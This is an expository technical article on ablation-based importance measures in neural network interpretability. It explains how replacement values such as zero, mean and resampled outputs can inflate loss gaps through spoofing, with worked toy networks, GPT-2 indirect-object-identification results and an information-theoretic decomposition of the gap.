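# Ablation-based importance measures: separating lost information from the model's reaction to the intervention

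## What an ablation does and what its loss gap is taken to show

Researchers use ablation to estimate how much one part of a trained neural network contributes to the network's behaviour. They run the network on an input, run it again with that part's output overwritten, and compare the results. They treat the size of any deterioration as evidence of how much the part matters. Ablation belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal calculations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes ablation as the basis of the field's causal tests.

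The damage from an ablation is only an indirect measure of the ablated part's importance. The overwritten part still passes a value on to the rest of the network, and that value can cause damage in addition to the damage from removing what the part normally supplies. Anyone who makes or judges such a measurement has to distinguish these two sources of damage.

### Components and the residual stream

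A neural network is a long calculation divided into blocks. Each block takes numbers from earlier blocks, computes new ones and passes them forward until the last block produces the output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, draw this as a graph whose points are blocks and whose arrows show which blocks use each other's results. A component is any part of the graph whose output a researcher can overwrite, such as a neuron, a whole layer, a direction in the space of internal values or a single arrow. Researchers can choose how finely to divide the network. At one extreme, each point could be a single addition or multiplication, and the graph would have at least as many points as the network has parameters.

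Most of the experiments on ablation concern transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The list starts out encoding the token and its position. Each layer then adds to it through attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token's stream separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream at the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

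The residual-stream picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its main consequence for ablation is that the stream at any depth is the starting list plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks. The stream does no processing itself, and every later layer takes its input from it, so a change to one head's output can reach everything downstream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model and the usual test subject, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, which makes 156 components at this level of detail.

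### Why an ablation has to write a value

Since contributions add, removing a head is the same as setting its output to zero, which is only one of the values it could be set to. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a work on shrinking networks, defines an intervention on a head as replacing the head's output with a fixed matrix C, so removing the head is the case C = 0.

A network has no value that stands for "absent" unless its training included one. Every component produced some output on every training input, and training adjusted the later weights to those outputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that later parts may rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset. Suppose a head adds roughly 5 to one entry of the stream whatever the text, and a later block subtracts 5. The 5 carries no information about the text, but replacing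 it with zero still makes the later block's result about 5 too low.

To ablate a component A, the researcher runs the network on an input x and replaces A's output, A(x), with some other value a. Common choices for a are zero, A's average output, and A's output on another input. The network computes everything before A as usual. It then computes each later component as usual from its immediate inputs, some of which have now changed. The values of later components can therefore shift a great deal, even though the researcher changes no weights and edits only A's output.

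### The ablation loss gap

Li and Janson write the resulting score as a difference in performance:

Δ(M, A) = P(M∖A) − P(M)

Here M is the full network, M∖A is the network with component A ablated, and P is an average loss, so higher means worse. They call Δ the ablation loss gap when P measures how far a network's output is from the output of M on the same inputs. M is at distance zero from itself, so the second term vanishes and the gap is the average distance between the normal and ablated outputs.

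For language models the usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a normal distribution of probabilities p and an ablated one q over the possible next tokens y,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The divergence uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. If an ablation changes a network's probabilities for two names from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Swapping p and q in this example gives 0.311 nats, so a report of a KL gap should state which distribution came first. Li and Janson put the normal output first.

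Li and Janson compare the ablated network with the intact network rather than with the correct answer. Their best reason is that the measurement is meant to help explain a particular network. They imagine a network that works out a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. Scored against correct answers, the part that adds the noise has a gap of zero, but an explanation of this network has to include it. A network may also give up some accuracy on a narrow task in exchange for better results elsewhere. Ablating the mechanism behind that trade would improve the score against correct answers, so a search for important parts would discard the mechanism. This can't happen when the network's own output is the standard, because no ablation can then score better than the intact network.

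Li and Janson also argue that using the network's output as the standard makes each example more informative, because the output gives a probability for every word, while a passage of text supplies only one of the words that could have come next. This argument is weaker if the aim is to measure accuracy, because it relies on the network's output being a fair stand-in for the truth. They concede that larger models achieve a loss more than 1 lower than GPT-2's, so GPT-2's predictions are some way from the truth and the two standards may lead to very different results.

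### Indirect object identification

Many published comparisons between ablation methods use a small task introduced by Wang and colleagues, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The rule is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. They traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads, including some that detect the repeated name, some that turn attention away from it, and some that copy the remaining name to the output.

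The task is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for using it: the right answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work on the circuit to compare with. But a result on one template-built task in one small model may not hold for other tasks or models.

IOI also brought the logit difference into common use as an alternative to KL divergence. This is the network's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, before the scores are converted to probabilities. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure, partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer. KL divergence cannot reveal them because it is positive whether the right answer becomes more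 or less likely. Wang and colleagues found such components in GPT-2 small, heads that consistently lower the score of the name they attend to.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm strips a network down to the connections a task needs, and an early version tried to maximise the logit difference. In a single run, the stripped-down network's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the known IOI circuit. Because the logit difference can rise above the full network's value as well as fall below it, an algorithm told to match that value would remove a connection at one point in the run but keep it at another. They judged KL divergence the "least flawed" measure they had tried, although it did poorly on one of their tasks.

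The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because KL divergence suits measuring how far an ablation moves a network from its normal behaviour, while logit difference suits measuring whether a component helps or hinders a particular answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends reporting several measures, at least one of them roughly linear in the raw scores, which takes little extra work.

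### What the scores are for

The oldest use of ablation is to rank a model's components by importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the practice to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 set each of the 144 attention heads in the language model BERT to zero in turn, recorded the drop in accuracy, and found that most heads contributed little.

A second use is finding circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that suffice for some behaviour. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues starts from the full network and works backwards from the output. It ablates one connection at a time and deletes the connection if the KL divergence from the full network rises by less than a set threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete the year a war ended so that it falls after the year the war began, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000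 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still uses the same kind of rule. Every decision in such a search depends on an ablation gap, so if the replacement value inflates the gap, the search keeps a connection whose information the task may not need, and someone then spends time explaining it. Cirillo and colleagues add that even small changes to the threshold can produce a different circuit.

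Engineers also use the scores to decide which parts of a network to prune, or delete, so that it takes less computation to run. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) set each head's output to zero on a few hundred reasoning problems and used the rise in loss against the correct answer as the head's importance score. They then protected the weights of high-scoring heads. With 20% of its weights removed, Llama-3-8B answered 70.8% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 43.9% under a standard method that uses no ablation. On school mathematics at the same level of pruning, the ablation-based method scored 65.4% and the standard method 72.1%. The scores evidently contain useful information, but not enough to outperform the standard method on every task.

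Pruning is also the one case in which harm done by the replacement value may belong in the score, because an engineer who will delete a head and leave zero in its place needs to know what effect the zero has. A researcher measuring what the head contributes needs to exclude that harm.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) gives an idea of how much a bad ranking can reduce accuracy after pruning. Mishra scored heads in models that reason step by step before answering, using either the rise in loss on the final answer or the rise in loss on the reasoning. The reasoning usually states the answer already, so the loss on the final answer was close to zero and the ranking based on it was close to arbitrary. Pruning by that ranking instead of the other lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points in one model of 1.5 billion parameters and by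 32.2 in another. Results for two larger models were too noisy to be conclusive. Mishra used the component's average as the replacement value throughout, so the bad ranking came from the choice of tokens. The results therefore don't show how often a poor replacement value produces a wrong score.

Ablation gaps serve as a yardstick too, and there an inflated gap flatters. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal values as a small number of active features. To grade one, researchers substitute its reconstruction for the original values and compute the share of loss "recovered" relative to zero ablation:

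(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 3.0, the reconstruction raises it to 3.35, and writing zeros raises it to 10, the reconstruction scores 95%. If a less damaging ablation raised the loss only to 4, the same reconstruction would score 65%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, objected to this measure because zeroing the whole residual stream does so much damage that even poor reconstructions score well. Their own autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet substituting it left GPT-4 with the loss of a model trained on a tenth of the computing power. The measure is still used, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

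### The question behind the measurement

Li and Janson ablated all 156 components of GPT-2 small on IOI, one at a time, with several replacement values. The average gap was 0.0584 nats with zero, 0.0405 with the component's average, and 0.0035 with a constant tuned for each component to minimize the gap. In the two-name example, these gaps would lower the favoured name's probability from 0.90 to about 0.77, 0.79 and 0.87. None of the replacement values depends on the input sentence, so all three ablations remove the same information. The nearly seventeenfold difference between the largest and smallest gaps must therefore come from the replacement values. Li and Janson divide the damage into deletion, the loss of what the component carried, and spoofing, the effect of false or incoherent information in the replacement.

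They do not define importance rigorously, and they grant that there may be no provably correct way to reduce a component's many effects to one number. They propose that the number should measure the best the model could have done on the task without the component, where doing well means staying close to the model's normal output. Everything except the component's value stays as training left it, and the replacement value contains no information about the current input. Earlier work measured performance without the component, but not the best possible performance. If two ablations both remove a component completely and one does more damage, the removal cannot have caused the extra damage, so a measure of importance should not count it.

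## How a replacement value can mislead the rest of the network

### Deletion and spoofing

Suppose a component's output A(x) carries information about the input x that later layers use. Replacing A(x) with another value a removes that information, and Li and Janson call the resulting damage deletion. The later layers process a just as they would A(x), because nothing in the network marks a as a replacement. If they treat a as information about x, it can do further damage, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

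Spoofing can take two forms. In the wrong-input form, the replacement fits some other input x′, so the network gives roughly the answer it would have given for x′. In the conflicting-clues form, the replacement contradicts the information about x in the untouched components. Later layers then receive a combination of values that no training input produced. Training never adjusted their weights for this combination, so there is no reason to expect a sensible result.

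The IOI task can illustrate both. Suppose a prompt repeats the name John, and we replace the output of one of the heads that detect repetition with the output it would have on a prompt that repeats Mary. The later heads that turn attention away from the repeated name might then avoid Mary, and the network would answer "John". Or the other detecting heads might still point to John, and the later heads would then receive signals to avoid both names, which no sentence in the task requires.

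Li and Janson use a small example to separate the effect of deleting a component's information from the effect of supplying information about the wrong input. A classifier has two possible inputs, x and x′, and depends entirely on component A to distinguish them. Its output probabilities are (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′. Without A, the reasonable output is (0.5, 0.5), and the KL divergence from the normal output is 1 × ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, about 0.69 nats. (Their text prints this loss as "log 0.5", which is negative, so the sign is a slip.) If the researcher instead writes A(x′) while the classifier runs on x, the classifier puts probability 1 on the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. The classifier has lost its information about x in both cases, but only the divergence for the (0.5, 0.5) output measures that loss alone. Resample ablation would pick the wrong input half the time here,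 so its average divergence is also infinite.

The example assumes that some value of A makes the classifier hedge. A real component may have no such value.

### Why "off-distribution" is a different complaint

People who study the importance of input features, such as the pixels of an image, have long worried about a problem similar to spoofing. Blanking out a feature can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and the score then reflects how the model behaves on such an input. Spoofing happens inside the network, and either problem can occur without the other.

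Li and Janson point out that a network's internal values nearly determine one another. For example, a neuron's value usually follows almost exactly from the values of the other neurons in its layer. Almost any change to one value, with the rest left alone, therefore gives an off-distribution combination. Even the least harmful constant is off-distribution in this sense, so calling a replacement off-distribution does little to distinguish good replacements from bad ones.

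An off-distribution value is also harmless if what is unusual about it doesn't affect the output of later layers. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, then adding any v for which Wv = 0 leaves the product unchanged, however unusual h + v is. They also consider a part of the representation that affects the output only through its sign. Replacing 3 with 0.2 there may create a combination of values that is new to the network, but the output stays the same. They add that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made, because a change that doesn't affect a layer's output can still invalidate a claim about the separate multiplications inside that layer.

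Grant and colleagues also build a small network in which an unusual value does mislead. It has three hidden units and outputs class A if any of them is active. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class-B inputs activate none. The third unit is inactive on every natural input. To test whether a direction encodes the class, they add the difference between the two class averages to each class-B representation and check whether the output changes. It changes to A in both class-B cases, but in one of them the first two units stay inactive and the change comes entirely from the third. A researcher who looked only at the output would count this case as confirmation, even though the network produced it through a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. This edit is an addition, not an ablation, but an ablation's replacement value can activate a normally inactive unit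 in the same way.

An ordinary replacement value can also mislead the rest of a network. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed to matter most, replaced those neurons' outputs, and measured the fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same type. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on formal reasoning fell by 32.9 percentage points when they used the neurons' values from the other problem in the pair, 8.0 points when they used the neurons' averages, and 6.2 points when they used zeros. On language tasks, the falls were 19.6, 6.2 and 8.5 points, respectively.

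Of the three replacements, only the swapped values are certain to be ones the neurons produce on real problems, yet they did by far the most harm. Han and colleagues describe this replacement as "not merely uninformative but actively misleading". The results probably overstate the difference, because they had selected the neurons by estimating the effect of this same swap. Even so, a researcher can't tell whether a replacement value causes spoofing just from how typical it is.

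### A component that outputs 4 or 6

The infinite loss in the two-input example comes from the classifier's complete certainty. A made-up network, not taken from any of the papers, gives finite numbers. Its component A outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and nothing else in the network distinguishes the two halves. There are two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and

probability of "yes" = sigmoid(3(a − 5)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

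The network therefore answers "yes" with probability 0.953 when a = 6 and 0.047 when a = 4.

Mean ablation replaces the value with 5, and the network then assigns "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every input. The gap is 0.953 × ln(0.953/0.5) + 0.047 × ln(0.047/0.5), or 0.50 nats.

Resample ablation replaces the value with 4 or 6 at random. Half the time, the replacement matches the original and the loss doesn't change. Otherwise the loss rises by 2.72 nats, so the average increase is 1.36 nats.

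Zero ablation gives a raw score of 3 × (0 − 5) = −15, which makes the output a near-certain "no". The gap from the original output is 14.10 nats on inputs where A would have been 6. It is 0.52 nats even where A would have been 4, because the original "no" was less certain. The average gap is 7.31 nats.

All three replacements remove the same information, yet the largest gap is more than fourteen times the smallest. Zero does badly because it is five times as far from 5 as either of the component's real values, and the later calculation treats it as an extreme reading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out more generally that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that remove input features, notes that a model trained with missing features is an exception, because it can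 learn to recognise zero as "missing", while any other model would treat it as a feature whose value is zero.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacement values on a common scale. They take two matched inputs with opposite answers, on which the component outputs a and a′, with midpoint m. A replacement v then has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The component's own value has a dose of +1, its value on the partner input has a dose of −1, and the midpoint has a dose of 0. In the 4-or-6 network, mean ablation always gives a dose of 0, and resampling gives +1 or −1 with equal chance. Zero ablation gives +5 when A would have been 4 and −5 when A would have been 6. In the second case, it moves A's output from 6 to 0, which is three times as far towards the wrong answer as swapping in the partner value of 4.

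Ahmad and colleagues got less tidy results in real models. They studied four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false, and intervened on the one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect in each model. The doses from resampling had a variance of 1.35 to 2.48, compared with 1 for a fair coin flip between +1 and −1. Mean ablation was close to neutral on average, but individual pairs had doses as large as 5.1. The largest doses don't necessarily reflect large displacements, because the formula divides by the difference between the pair's two values. When those values are close together, even a modest displacement gives a large dose.

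Mean ablation comes out best in the 4-or-6 network only because this network happens to give a hedged output when it receives 5. Nothing in training pushed it to do so, since A never outputs 5. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives a comparable example from language models, where averaging the lists of numbers that represent "brilliant" and "terrible" does not produce a representation of "mediocre".

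A small change to the network can make mean ablation worse than zero ablation. The raw scores of "yes" and "no" stay at 3(a − 5) and 0, but we add a third answer, "other". Its raw score is 10 when a is less than 0.5 away from 5, and otherwise it is switched off, with probability zero. The network behaves exactly as before on every real input, because 4 and 6 are both too far from 5 to switch on "other". But mean ablation now gives "other" more than 99.9% of the probability, and its gap rises from 0.50 to 9.81 nats, while the gap for zero ablation stays at 7.31. The best constants are now 4.5 and 5.5, the values closest to 5 that leave "other" off, and their gap is 0.76.

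The damage at 5 belongs with the conflicting-clues form because the network computes something it never computed in training. Here a single value between the two familiar ones is enough to cause this, without a second component that conflicts with it.

### Dividing the gap into three parts

These numbers suggest a way to divide an ablation loss gap. It applies to total ablations, Li and Janson's term for ablations whose replacement value is independent of the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify, and so does any fixed constant. Let R stand for everything else that the later layers receive, and let Y be an answer drawn at random from the full network's output probabilities. Then

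gap = I(Y; A | R) + shortfall + excess gap

- I(Y; A | R) is a conditional mutual information: the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows R. It is an information floor, and no total ablation can have a smaller gap.
- The shortfall is the distance between that floor and the gap of the frozen network with its best constant in place of A.
- The excess gap is whatever the chosen ablation costs beyond the best constant. It can't be negative, because a random replacement is an average over constants and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

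Li and Janson introduced the excess gap and attribute all of it to spoofing. The floor is an addition to their account. It rests on an identity that Covert, Lundberg and Lee derived for input features in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), and it takes only a few lines to prove.

Write p(y | A, R) for the full network's output, and p̄(y | R) for the average of that output over all inputs with the same R. Fix a replacement value a. The ablated network receives only R and a constant, so its output is some distribution q(y | R). Multiplying and dividing by p̄ inside the logarithm splits the average divergence in two:

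E[KL(p ‖ q)] = E[Σ p · ln(p / p̄)] + E[Σ p · ln(p̄ / q)]

The first term is I(Y; A | R) by definition. In the second term, the logarithm depends on the input only through R, so averaging over inputs with the same R turns p into p̄. The second term is therefore E[KL(p̄ ‖ q)], which is never negative, so every constant replacement has a gap of at least I(Y; A | R). The same bound holds for every random replacement that is independent of the input, because its gap is an average of the gaps of constant replacements.

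The proof needs the full network's output to come first in the KL divergence, the order Li and Janson use. It also shows that the ablated network would reach the floor only if it output p̄, the ideal hedge given everything it still receives. Covert and colleagues recommend this hedge as the standard of comparison for input features, because any other replacement for the missing features may inflate the apparent effect of removing them.

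In the 4-or-6 network R says nothing about which half an input belongs to. The uncertainty about Y is ln 2 = 0.69 nats without A and 0.19 nats with it, so the floor is 0.50. The full division, in nats, is:

| Network | Replacement | Floor | Shortfall | Excess gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | Mean | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two answers | Resample | 0.50 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
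| Two answers | Zero | 0.50 | 0 | 6.81 | 7.31 |
| Three answers | Best constant | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Three answers | Resample | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| Three answers | Zero | 0.50 | 0.26 | 6.55 | 7.31 |
| Three answers | Mean | 0.50 | 0.26 | 9.05 | 9.81 |

Resampling has the same total gap in both networks and misleads both to the same degree. But its excess gap falls from 0.86 to 0.60 when the third answer is added, because the best constant is worse there. At 4.5 or 5.5 the network favours one answer, which is a mild case of spoofing, and the 0.26 nats of loss this adds are counted in the shortfall. The excess gap is therefore a minimum estimate of spoofing. Li and Janson accept that some spoofing remains even at the best constant. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, there may be no value that is neutral between inputs.

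Counterfactual ablation falls outside this division. Its replacement value comes from an input matched to x, so the value can still carry information about x, and the ablation's gap could in principle drop below the floor. In a conference talk on their paper, Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as evidence for spoofing, because it removes less information than the best constant yet causes a larger loss. Missing information can't explain the extra loss. The argument is sound, but the extra loss is modest for single components. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the gap at the best constant is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap.

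### Information a component carries and information the network reads from it

The shortfall can be large even without spoofing. For example, the two-answer network could have another component, B, that always outputs the same number as A. If the later layers receive B's output but don't use it, the network's answers are unchanged and mean ablation of A still raises the loss by 0.50 nats. But R now includes B, which determines A. Given R, A adds no information about Y, so I(Y; A | R) = 0 and the entire 0.50 nats moves from the floor to the shortfall. The same happens whenever the rest of what later layers receive determines A.

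The information that only A carries is easy to confuse with the information that this network gets from A. Here, A carries no unique information, but the network gets everything it uses to answer from A. An ablation acts on the network as trained, so the 0.50 nats it measures reflect the information the network gets from A.

In a transformer, the floor is probably close to zero in most cases. The residual stream that an attention head reads also continues to later layers, so for most heads, those layers receive nearly everything needed to recompute the head's output. A head in the last layer is a likely exception, because it can bring information from earlier tokens into the final token's stream, and the few steps left before the prediction have no access to those earlier tokens.

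A floor of zero doesn't make a head unimportant, because later layers have fixed weights and may be unable to repeat the head's work. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) offers a measure that takes such limits into account. Ordinary mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could infer. Usable information measures how much a clue improves prediction within a restricted family of predictors, comparing the best predictor with the clue to the best one without it. Processing can't increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information by putting a pattern into a form the predictors can handle, which is roughly what a useful head does.

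The gap at the best constant is a similar quantity. The restricted family is the frozen network with one adjustable constant in place of A, and the gap is the log loss of its best member in predicting Y minus the log loss of the full network. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies the idea to a model's internal representations. It trains one small predictor on a baseline plus the representation and another on the baseline plus zeros, then takes the difference in their performance. That difference is closer to a usable version of I(Y; A | R), because the new predictors, unlike a frozen network, can learn to use whatever the baseline contains.

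Covert and colleagues make the same distinction for input features. One of their scores measures how well the best predictor anyone could train on a set of features would perform, and the other measures how well an existing model performs with that set. The scores agree if the model is optimal and the missing features are averaged over their distribution conditional on the known ones. In that case, with log loss, a feature's contribution is the conditional mutual information I(Y; A | R). Neither condition is met when a constant replaces the output of a component in a frozen network.

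Which quantity a researcher needs depends on the purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion about a related dispute over input features in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, where different choices worked better in their two applications, credit risk and biological discovery. To explain how a particular network computes its answer, a researcher needs to know what it reads from A, and an unused copy elsewhere shouldn't lower A's score. The floor is the right quantity for a researcher asking whether removing A would remove the information from the network. Ablation can settle this second question only when the gap is near zero. The floor is never higher than the gap at any constant, so a gap near zero shows that A adds almost no information about the output beyond what the later layers receive from elsewhere. A large gap, even at the best constant, doesn't show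 that the information would be lost, because the next component may contain a perfect copy of A.

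## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean, resampled, noisy or counterfactual

Every ablation score depends on what the researcher writes in the component's place. These are the common choices for a component A on an input x:

| Ablation | Value written in place of A(x) | Can the value carry information about x? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Mean | The average of A over a set of inputs | No |
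| Peak | The most common value of A over a set of inputs | No |
| Resample | A's value on another input, drawn at random | No |
| Noise | A(x) plus random noise | Yes |
| Counterfactual | A's value on an input matched to x | Yes |

Arora's *The Hittite problem* compares the researcher to a spy who can tamper with a government's internal messages but can't read them. Zero ablation erases a message, mean ablation replaces it with a typical one, and resample ablation replaces it with a random past message. The analogy suggests why none of these is automatically neutral. An office that receives no message may raise an alarm, and a typical message such as "all clear" still conveys information, which may be false.

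### Zero, mean and peak ablation

Zero ablation tests how the network would behave if the component added nothing to the residual stream. It needs no data and suits an engineer who plans to delete the component, but it measures lost information poorly because zero is an arbitrary value for most components.

Mean ablation tests how the network would behave if the component gave its average output on every input. It keeps any fixed offset that later layers rely on and removes only the variation across inputs. Li and Janson give a condition under which the mean is the best constant. Let A(x) be the component's normal output on input x, and suppose the network's output is M·a + b when the component's output is set to a, where M and b can vary with the input but M is independent of A(x). Replacing A(x) with a constant a then causes an average squared error of E‖M(A(x) − a)‖², and the mean of A(x)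 minimizes this error.

In a linear network it is also easy to compare the replacements. Take a component that outputs a single number with mean m and variance V, and a network that simply adds this number to its output. The average squared errors are:

- mean ablation: V
- resample ablation: 2V
- zero ablation: V + m²

Resampling doubles V because the original and the replacement vary independently. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) derives approximate versions of the resampling and zero results for transformer components. For a component that outputs 4 or 6 equally often, V is 1 and m is 5, so the errors are 1 for the mean, 2 for resampling and 26 for zero. Zero does more damage than resampling only when the squared average exceeds the variance. Real networks aren't linear, so the mean can be a very bad choice, as it was when the value 5 switched on a third answer that no real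 input produces.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation as an alternative to the mean. They supposed that a neuron has a resting value when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Ablation would then do damage both by removing information and by adding "noise" as the replacement moves away from the resting value. To estimate that value, they sorted a neuron's outputs into narrow bins and used the midpoint of the bin with the most values.

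The gains were small. With a random half of the attention neurons ablated, the language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 51.3% of the time with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros, compared with 60.1% when intact. In an image model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. Most of these neurons have outputs centred on zero, so the three replacement values are often nearly the same. The peak also isn't neutral for a neuron with two peaks. In the two-answer network from the previous section, peak ablation would replace the output with a constant, either 4 or 6, and the gap would be 1.36 nats, compared with 0.50 for the mean. Peak ablation is now mainly of historical interest, since optimal ablation searches directly for the least harmful constant.

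### Positions, prompt lengths and the first token

A transformer component's typical output may differ between token positions, so Li and Janson compute a separate average for each position, using 20,000 IOI prompts. These prompts vary in length, and if one is longer than all the others, the average at its last position is that prompt's own value, so substituting it removes nothing. To avoid this, they pool all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards and use one average for them. A small sample causes a similar problem at every position, because an average over four or five prompts still resembles those prompts and may bias the network towards the names in them.

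They also do not ablate the first position. Every prompt starts with the same padding token, so a component's output there is the same for every input and carries no information to delete. Attention heads may still read from this position when no other token gives a strong signal, so overwriting it could disturb them. This choice matters for zero ablation, whereas mean and resample ablation would write back the value already there.

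Resample ablation requires aligning two prompts that may differ in length. After trying other alignments, Li and Janson chose to use the first tokens of the other prompt if it is longer and add padding at its start if it is shorter. A report of a resampling score should state the alignment, since it determines which word's values are placed at each position.

### The case for resampling

Resample ablation tests whether changing a component from one of its normal values to another affects the rest of the network. In *Causal scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues use it to test explanations of a network. They resample whatever an explanation treats as unimportant and check whether the network still performs as well. They prefer resampling to zero and mean ablation.

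Zero and the mean can both lie outside the range of values the component normally produces. If its outputs form a ring, for example, their average falls in the empty middle. A resampled value is always one the component really produces, but its combination with the values of the untouched components is usually still one the network does not normally produce.

Their second reason is that a constant can shift performance in either direction. They imagine a model that predicts a number, and predicts a higher one when a certain module is set to its average, a value the module never takes on real inputs. The module is unimportant on the data under study. But mean ablation makes performance worse if the model's predictions on that data are generally too high, so the module looks useful, and improves performance if they are generally too low, so the module looks harmful. Resampling avoids both errors.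 Measuring the distance from the network's normal output, as Li and Janson do, would rule out an apparent improvement, but the unimportant module would still get a positive score.

Their last reason is that constants remove variation that the network may depend on. Suppose a network was trained with dropout, which randomly sets parts of it to zero. It normally computes its output from modules 1 and 2, but when module 2 is switched off it uses module 3 instead and performs almost as well. Module 2's average output is zero, so zero and mean ablation both trigger this fallback, and module 2 appears to do nothing. Resampling leaves module 2 switched on but with the wrong value, and performance drops significantly. Chan and colleagues concede that the example is "somewhat unrealistic".

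A modified two-answer network shows the same pattern numerically. Component A still outputs 4 or 6, but a second component B now outputs the same value as A on every input, and the network uses B instead whenever A is within 0.5 of 5. Mean ablation sets A to 5, so the network uses B, which still has the original value, and the gap is zero. Resampling A still gives a gap of 1.36 nats.

The right score depends on what the researcher wants to know. Li and Janson ask about the best the network could have done without a component, and for A the correct score is zero because the network can do without it. But on every normal input the network uses A and ignores B, so an explanation that leaves A out would be wrong. A resampling gap of zero is therefore stronger evidence that a component is irrelevant than a mean gap of zero, because it shows that the output stays the same whichever normal value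 the component takes. A mean gap of zero shows only that one constant is good enough.

### The case against resampling

Resampling is a less reliable measure of how much a component matters. Li and Janson object that a resampled value misrepresents the input, as in their two-input classifier, where the average loss was infinite.

Guo and colleagues tested several replacements on factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". They squared the change in the margin between GPT-2 small's scores for the right answer and a wrong one, averaged it over 500 prompts and divided by twice the margin's variance. For the first layer's MLP block, values from other factual prompts scored 0.202 when drawn at random and 0.181 when drawn from prompts with similar margins and similar contributions from each layer. Values from IOI prompts scored 0.196, Gaussian noise 0.101 and zero about 0.078. Values from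 other prompts scored roughly twice as high as noise, which is hard to explain if the main problem is that replacements fall outside the component's normal range.

Under squared error, resampling would score twice as high as the mean even in a perfectly linear network, so a higher score for resampling doesn't show that it sets off a special reaction. In a rerun, the matched values scored 0.170 and the mean 0.103, a ratio of about 1.7. The order of the replacements can also change. On IOI, zero did more damage to the same block than the matched values did.

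Pochinkov and colleagues found a much larger penalty for resampling. With half of Mistral's attention neurons ablated, resampling gave an accuracy between 17.9% and 27.0%, compared with at least 48.0% for the three constants. But with 90% of neurons ablated in the language model RoBERTa, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method, 11.3 compared with 13.0 for zero. In these tests, the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, whereas Chan and colleagues defend taking them from other examples of the same data.

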